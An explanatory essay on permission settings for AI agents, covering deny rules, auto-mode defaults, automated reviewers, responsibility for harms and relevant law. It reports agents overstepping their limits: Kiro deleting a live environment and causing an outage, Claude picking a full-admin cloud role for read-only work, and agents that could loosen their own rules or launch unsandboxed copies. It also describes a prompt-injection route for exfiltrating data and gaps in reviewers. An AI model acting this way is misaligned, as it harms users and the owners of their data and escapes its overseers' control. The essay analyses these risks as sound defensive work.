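The incident shows which protections would have worked, though one case can't show how often this happens. A mail connection that could read and label messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox however long the conversation became. So would a rule, enforced by the program, that required a prompt before each deletion. A sandbox on her computer wouldn't have helped, because the agent was using an account she had rightly given it. Anthropic likewise advises Claude Code users to add a deny rule for limits that must hold, instead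 of relying on the conversation.

### When the agent edits its own settings

A deny rule is a line in a file, so an agent that can edit the file can remove the rule or add another that allows what the first one blocked.

Tightening a rule and loosening one carry different risks. If the agent adds an unnecessary rule that makes it ask before deleting files, Dana loses some time. If it adds a rule that lets it delete files without asking, nobody checks later deletions. At the earlier rate of one unwanted deletion in 500, the chance of at least one in the next 100 deletions is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. Dana is also more likely to notice the stricter rule, because it adds a prompt, while the looser one removes prompts.

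This suggests that an agent may tighten its own limits but should never loosen them without the user's approval. The rule is sound for a single action, but a stricter setting can cause worse problems than a delay.

An agent that tightens its own limits can interrupt a task at a bad moment. If it blocks its own access to the archive after moving half of a trial's files, a colleague's analysis may fail because the data is now in two places. The agent can't fix this alone, because restoring its access would mean loosening a limit.

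A stricter setting can also bring back approval fatigue. A planted instruction to "be extra careful and confirm everything" could have this effect while looking like a safety measure.

There is better evidence that strict limits lead people to turn protection off. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by Codex's default limits switch to full access, which removes the sandbox, or write rules that let far too many commands run outside it. One user's settings always allowed the command that starts a new copy of Codex with no sandbox or prompts. An agent with that permission could hand its work to a second agent that had no limits. Claude Code's auto mode blocks agents from launching others this way by default.

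Isolating an agent can weaken security monitoring. Claude Cowork ran the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and companies' security software couldn't detect suspicious activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring.

An agent should be able to tighten its limits only for the current session, and it should tell the user so that she can reverse the change. The limits users run into most often should be loose enough to work with. For example, OpenAI (2026) lets its own staff use Codex with write access throughout a folder of development projects, and sends many approval requests to an automated reviewer. But administrators have removed full access from the available modes, so staff can't turn the sandbox off when a limit frustrates them.

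### How products protect the settings

Commands run in Codex's sandbox cannot write to its settings folder. Claude Code's auto mode relies partly on a reviewer's judgment. The reviewer is instructed to block changes to the agent's own permissions, and an allow rule can't approve such a change in advance. Sending keystrokes to the agent's own terminal window to operate the program's menus also counts as a permission change. But the reviewer can miss things, and in the mode that bypasses permission checks, the agent can edit its settings files freely.

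Cursor protects its sensitive configuration files from commands in the sandbox, but it also invites users to change one of its settings files through the agent. A user can say that every command for Amazon's cloud service needs approval, and the agent adds that sentence to the file. The same file can also hold instructions to allow actions. To permit only stricter changes, a program would have to decide which of two English sentences is stricter, and no fixed check can do that reliably. A program could make this comparison if the limits were ordered from narrower to wider, as they are in ConLeash.

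Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, has a mode in which a fast model approves safe actions. That model can never approve reading or changing the agent's own configuration, so the user gets a prompt unless a rule already covers the action.

Devin's sandbox can also grow during a session. Shell commands inside it run without prompts, but the agent's editing tools work outside it and need permission. Cognition explains that if the user responds by granting write access to a folder, the sandbox expands to include that folder. Suppose Dana gives the agent write access to the archive to correct one index file. Every later shell command can then change or delete anything in the archive without a prompt. Dana made the decision herself, but because the prompt was about an edit, she may not have realized that her answer also covered commands.

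### Whose settings win

Products differ on whose settings take priority when an employer, a project and the user have all supplied them. The table ranks the settings from highest to lowest priority. It is based on documentation from Cursor and Cognition, and on Docker's *Permissions*, which covers a tool for running agents that other people have written.

| Priority | Cursor's sandbox | Devin's permission rules | Docker's safety mode |
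|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cursor's fixed rules and the team's policies | The organization's rules | The option chosen when starting the session |
| 2 | The project's file | Approvals given during the session | The user's saved settings |
| 3 | The user's own file | The project's files | The agent author's defaults |
| 4 | | The user's own file | Docker's default |

In Cursor and Devin, local files can't weaken restrictions an administrator has set. Dana's employer could forbid access to payroll once, and neither she nor the agent could undo that by editing a project file.

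The products differ more in how they rank the project's files. In Cursor and Devin, these take precedence over the user's own file. This helps teams that want the same limits for everyone, but it also means that the settings in a project downloaded from a stranger override the user's. Docker reverses the order, so an agent's author can never override a safety mode that the user has chosen. A deny rule from either the author or the user still blocks an action, even if the other allows it.

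In Claude Code, a project's setting for the starting permission mode overrides the user's, but a project can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses checks. It can choose the mode that accepts file edits automatically, where `rm` commands inside the working folder mostly run without a prompt. A project can therefore loosen the limits on deletion for a user who would otherwise have started in Manual mode. Settings files that come with a project also need protection against attackers, and Anthropic has fixed several flaws that let such files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder.

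Docker's rule protects only users who have chosen a safety mode. An agent's author may set it to run every action without asking, and that setting applies to everyone else. Docker advises users to read an agent's configuration before running it, or to save their own safety mode first.

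## Defaults, and who answers when nobody was asked

Many users never open an agent's settings. For them the default decides, so whoever picked it has chosen on their behalf.

### Why people keep the setting they get

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When newcomers were non-donors by default, 42 percent chose to become donors, compared with 82 percent who stayed donors when that was the default. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent of them chose to donate.

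The third group's choices show which default came closer to what people wanted. Most were willing to donate, and the first default hid this. To learn which permission mode an agent's users prefer, a company would have to make new users pick one with nothing preselected. It can't tell from the share of users who stay in a mode they never chose.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), though the effect varied widely between studies. Roughly, if half of people choose an option when they have to ask for it, about three quarters end up with it when they would have to decline it.

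People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because it feels like what they already have. Defaults had a larger effect in studies where one of the last two reasons applied. Effort can't explain much in Claude Code, where pressing Shift+Tab changes the mode. A recommendation probably explains more, since a user who hears that the maker tested a mode and found it safer has a reason to leave it on. But none of the 58 studies concerned agents, so their average is only a rough guide.

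### Defaults from the vendor, the employer and the agent

| Who sets the default | Example | Who can see it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Claude Code starts sessions in auto mode | The user, in the status bar | The user, with a keypress or a settings file |
| The employer | Garner Health, a healthcare company, sets auto mode for all 550 employees | Employees see the mode, but may not know who chose it | An administrator; employees can switch only among the modes left open to them |
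| The agent | It archives files because Dana didn't say whether to delete them | Anyone who reads the record of its actions | Whoever can undo the action, if anyone can |

Employers know things that the vendor doesn't. Evan Magnussen, a manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, wrote deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders.

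The agent's own defaults are the hardest to notice, because no settings page lists them. Anthropic reports that when someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automated reviewer blocked this. Otherwise the role could have outlasted the session, and a colleague who found it months later might have assumed that a person had chosen it.

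### How auto mode became the default

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the product's existing default "purposefully conservative" because it asked for approval of every file write and shell command. Within nine months, Anthropic had replaced that default nearly everywhere.

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic offers auto mode as a preview that users can turn on |
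| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans start in auto mode; Enterprise customers and those who connect through the API or a cloud provider still have to turn it on |
| Late October | Anthropic begins extending the new default to most of its other Claude apps, for Pro, Max and Team customers |
| By December | Auto mode is the starting mode for Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |

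Anthropic changed the default mainly because people weren't reading the prompts, as its experiment with paid testers suggested. It also reported that many users had already given up on them. About 62 percent had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or pressed "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. The company also had a commercial reason. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, a measure of convenience rather than safety.

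An automated reviewer is an improvement for someone who bypasses every check, but a new default doesn't automatically switch those people because they have already chosen another mode. Claude Code keeps a user's saved starting mode, though it may ask once whether she wants to switch. The default automatically switches only people who had never chosen a mode and were still getting prompts. Some of them clicked through by reflex, but those who read the prompts carefully lost a check that worked, unless they noticed the change and reversed it.

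Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that the reviewer is better than constant approvals but pointed out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. In his example, a software package's instructions have the agent download model files before running the tests, and the download program secretly sends out the user's data. The step looks like routine setup, so he couldn't see how any reviewer would catch it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

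Another objection is that individual users had less say than Enterprise administrators. Anthropic announced the change on 7 August and made it a week later for individual users, who saw a notice in the product. Enterprise administrators got longer to review it, and Anthropic promised to email them before switching their organizations. Some extra time makes sense, because an administrator decides for many people and may have legal duties to check. But individuals have nobody to review the change for them. If Dana's employer had bought a Team plan instead of an Enterprise one, her starting mode would have changed in August unless an administrator had already set it.

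Anthropic's documentation lists exceptions to the new default. Organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual mode. So do recent versions of Claude Code when another program runs them with no mode set. There may be nobody to answer a prompt in that case, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval and doesn't have it. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

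Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. A default can't be set according to that advice, because the default applies before anyone has said what the session is for.

### What five commercial agents did with their settings

A default is easier to accept if the user can see what it does and change it. Michael and Roesner checked whether users could do this in May and June 2026 with the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes. They gave each agent access to a test mailbox or a folder where the product allowed it, asked it to do small tasks under each available setting, then withdrew access and tried again.

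How often ChatGPT asked for approval depended on which mode the user had picked. Chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode, which works through a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings and took actions without asking, including some, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in chat mode.

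The Claude chatbot has three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". The researchers had chosen "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the program had marked the request as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

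Michael and Roesner think an automated reviewer was working without the user's knowledge. The log partly supports this, since it shows that some step in the program waived the approval. But they couldn't inspect the program, and Claude's statement that it had inferred permission from the request is weak evidence of what the program did. A draft also does less harm than a sent email. Still, the label was wrong, and the user had no setting that would make it true. She could only allow the tool, block it, or accept a setting under which it sometimes ran without asking her.

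Claude Cowork had a misleading message too. Its request for permission to delete files indicated that the permission would end when the user started a new task. New sessions started without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and could still delete files if someone reopened it. Users could permanently withdraw the access only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

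Codex did best on openness because its automated review was off by default and had a visible switch, though the switch covered every tool in the session at once. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or a reviewer that users can barely see or control. They tested early-summer versions, before Anthropic extended auto mode to its other apps, so some details may have changed.

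### Blame without control, and control without blame

Settings like these affect who takes the blame when something goes wrong. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens" in auto mode, so he leaves it and checks each action himself when he works on live systems. Someone who doesn't know which mode she is in is less clearly responsible.

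Madeleine Clare Elish studied such cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, even when that person had little control over the outcome, and that this protects the system and its maker. She calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice. Public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes.

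A permission prompt can put its reader in the same position. After 50 harmless prompts, only about 5 percent of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous one. Suppose Dana approves the `find` command at that point. The agent's maker can point to her approval in the log, but it could have predicted that nearly everyone would approve by then.

Removing the prompt creates the opposite worry, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). If a machine learns, its maker can't fully predict what it will do and its user can't fully control it, so neither seems to deserve the blame. An automated reviewer might widen this gap, because Dana never saw the command, the reviewer isn't a person, and the maker can say it warned her that the reviewer makes mistakes.

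The two worries call for different remedies only if responsibility is a single thing. But it has separate parts, which can fall to different people: someone has to explain what happened, and someone may deserve blame or have to pay. Dana can explain what she asked for even if she doesn't deserve blame for the deletion, and her employer can pay for repeating a colleague's measurements without having done anything wrong. People still made decisions even if there was no prompt. Dana gave the task, she or her employer gave the agent access to the folder, and the maker chose the default and built the reviewer, so the danger is that each will hold the others responsible.

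### The Kiro outage

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a dispute of this kind over an outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report on it. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, the service that shows customers what they spend on AWS.

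Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected one service in one region, and the company said any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused it. It also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting.

Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an agent made it. The outage required both an agent that chose to delete the environment and permissions that allowed it to. One outage can't show whether agents make such choices more often than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do.

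Calling the accident "user error" places the fault with the person nearest to it. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who used them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, though such changes normally required it. If so, the agent inherited the engineer's permissions by default, and the engineer may not have known how broad they were.

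Amazon's response supports this reading. After the outage, it made review by a colleague mandatory before anyone gets access to live systems, and it added staff training. A company that blamed only one engineer's carelessness would have had less reason to change the procedure for everyone. The outage therefore fits Elish's account fairly well, but the public reports don't say whether the engineer approved the deletion at a prompt, had turned the prompts off, or suffered any consequences, so outsiders can't judge how much control the engineer had.

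Matthias's responsibility gap didn't arise here, at least from the customers' side. Amazon ran the service, built the agent and employed the engineer, so it had to explain the outage whichever was at fault. Dana's case would be harder, because the agent's maker, her employer and the owner of the lost files are different parties.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One blocked checkout for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said only one incident involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that somebody deleted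 the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

This time a person stood between the agent and the system, and the mistake still got through. Amazon again cited user error, but added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Trusting a confident answer from an employer-provided tool is a predictable mistake for an engineer to make, and the law has begun to address it.

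### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

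Awareness is a modest goal, since developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who knew of incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than others did. Article 14 also requires oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy, and a prompt that people approve 97 percent of the time may not meet that standard. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance, but it does require human oversight, so an automated reviewer couldn't replace people entirely.

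These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that tidies a shared folder probably wouldn't be.

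Product liability comes sooner. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules on defective products, and member states have to bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive treats software as a product and a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand as the manufacturer. If a defect injures someone or destroys her personal data, the company has to compensate her even if it wasn't careless, and its terms of use can't exclude this liability.

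The directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. If a defective agent deleted Dana's family photos, she might have a claim, but her colleague would have none under this directive for the research measurements. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. The bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will be responsible for any money it loses them.

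A claimant also has to show that the product was defective. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and its presentation and labelling are taken into account. The wording of a permission setting could therefore matter. A button labelled "Needs approval" leads people to expect that they will be asked. Anthropic, however, warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". A court would have to decide how much such a warning lowers the safety that users are entitled to expect from a mode the maker turned on for them.

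The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian lawmaker Brando Benifei discuss the resulting gaps, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the rules.

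American law on "electronic agents" is older and mainly concerns contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. If Dana's agent bought more storage instead of clearing the folder, she or her employer would probably have to pay, even though nobody had approved the purchase.

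The 1999 act treats a program as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. But its official comments also address the possibility of programs that act autonomously, and leave room for courts to interpret the act accordingly. It is still unsettled how courts will treat an agent misled by a planted instruction, because someone could dispute whether its purchase was really the user's act.

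The same act gives a confirmation step some legal weight. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. A shop that asks "Buy 10 terabytes?" before charging her removes that ground for canceling, whether or not she reads the question. Section 10 doesn't apply when the person's own agent made the mistake. Responsibility for a deleted file depends on other law, such as negligence, and on the terms of use, rather than on these contract rules.

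### Who should narrow the agent's permissions

Legal duties to pay take effect after the harm. In May 2026, AI companies, government institutes and researchers met in Singapore to discuss, among other things, how to prevent harm from agents. The resulting consensus lists least privilege first among its principles for agents. It adds that an agent's permissions should change with its task, and that wider access should require explicit authorization rather than carry over from broad permissions granted earlier.

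This principle rules out AWS's reported practice of letting an agent inherit the engineer's own permissions. Under the principle, an agent asked to repair one part of Cost Explorer would have needed separate permission to delete the whole environment. The engineer might still have approved the deletion, but would have had to decide on that action specifically.

The Singapore consensus also divides up the work. Developers of agents should tie permissions to the task and check each tool call before it runs. The organization that deploys the agent should decide which actions need fresh authorization and make sure the agent doesn't run with excessive access to the computer. Cloud platforms should provide isolated places for agents to work. This division gives an investigator a specific question for each party. Dana, for example, could ask the maker why the program didn't check the deletion, and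 the employer why the agent could delete other people's files. The division doesn't settle who pays, and the participants acknowledged that methods for attributing responsibility are still immature.

Official guidance in several countries recommends least privilege for agents. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, tells organizations not to let agents use administrator privileges. But least privilege for agents isn't a binding rule in itself.

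### Logs, notices and revocation

If nobody approves an action beforehand, people need some way to check it afterwards. The usual log lists what the agent did. To show who is answerable, it also has to record what allowed each action and where that permission came from. Dana's log might look like this:

| Action | What allowed or blocked it | Who set that up | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
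| Listed the shared folder | An allow rule | Dana, in March | Nothing to undo |
| Tried to open a payroll file | A deny rule | Her employer | Nothing to undo |
| Moved 3,688 old files to the archive | The automated reviewer | The vendor, by default | Yes |
| Moved 312 files that a colleague opened last week | The automated reviewer | The vendor, by default | Yes, but her analysis may fail meanwhile |

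The third column would prevent both problems with blame. Nobody could present the last move as Dana's approval, and the vendor couldn't say that no one had made the decision.

A complete log is no more readable than a complete set of prompts. Suppose the log lists all 4,000 files separately and eight of the moves were mistakes, the 1-in-500 rate used earlier. If Dana checks 50 entries at random, her chance of finding at least one mistake is about 1 − (1 − 50/4,000)⁸, or 10 percent. She would have to check roughly 330 entries for an even chance. Grouping the moves by owner and last use, as the table does, puts the suspicious ones on a single line.

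Logs need protection too, because they can contain passwords and private text that the agent handled, and because an agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake. The AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, and the organizations that use those systems will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

A notice saves people from checking the log. Dana's colleagues need a notice more than she does, because nobody asked them and they know which files they still use. The agent could send each of them a list of their own archived files with a button to restore them. This would let them object while the files still exist, though it wouldn't count as consent.

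Notices about changed defaults are easier to miss. In a terminal, Claude Code announces its new starting mode once, at the top of the first session affected. About half of the Chrome users surveyed by Harbach and colleagues hadn't noticed a quiet permission prompt, so some people will probably miss this notice too. The status bar keeps showing the mode, but that helps only people who know what "auto mode" means. A clearer notice would say that a model now approves actions the user used to approve, and put the button for switching back beside it.

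Finally, people have to be able to end a permission they object to. European data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and Cowork's folder access wouldn't have met that standard if it had applied. Michael and Roesner's method of withdrawing the permission and then asking the agent to repeat the task is a good test for any product.

In older versions of Claude Code, when an administrator turned off auto mode, sessions already running stayed in it, so an agent could have kept working overnight under the old setting. Since version 2.1.251, a running session leaves auto mode once the administrator's setting reaches it.

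Withdrawing the agent's own access may still not be enough. A login it created, a role it granted or a nightly job it scheduled can keep working after its permissions end. The log should list all the access the agent created, so that whoever shuts the agent down can revoke that too.
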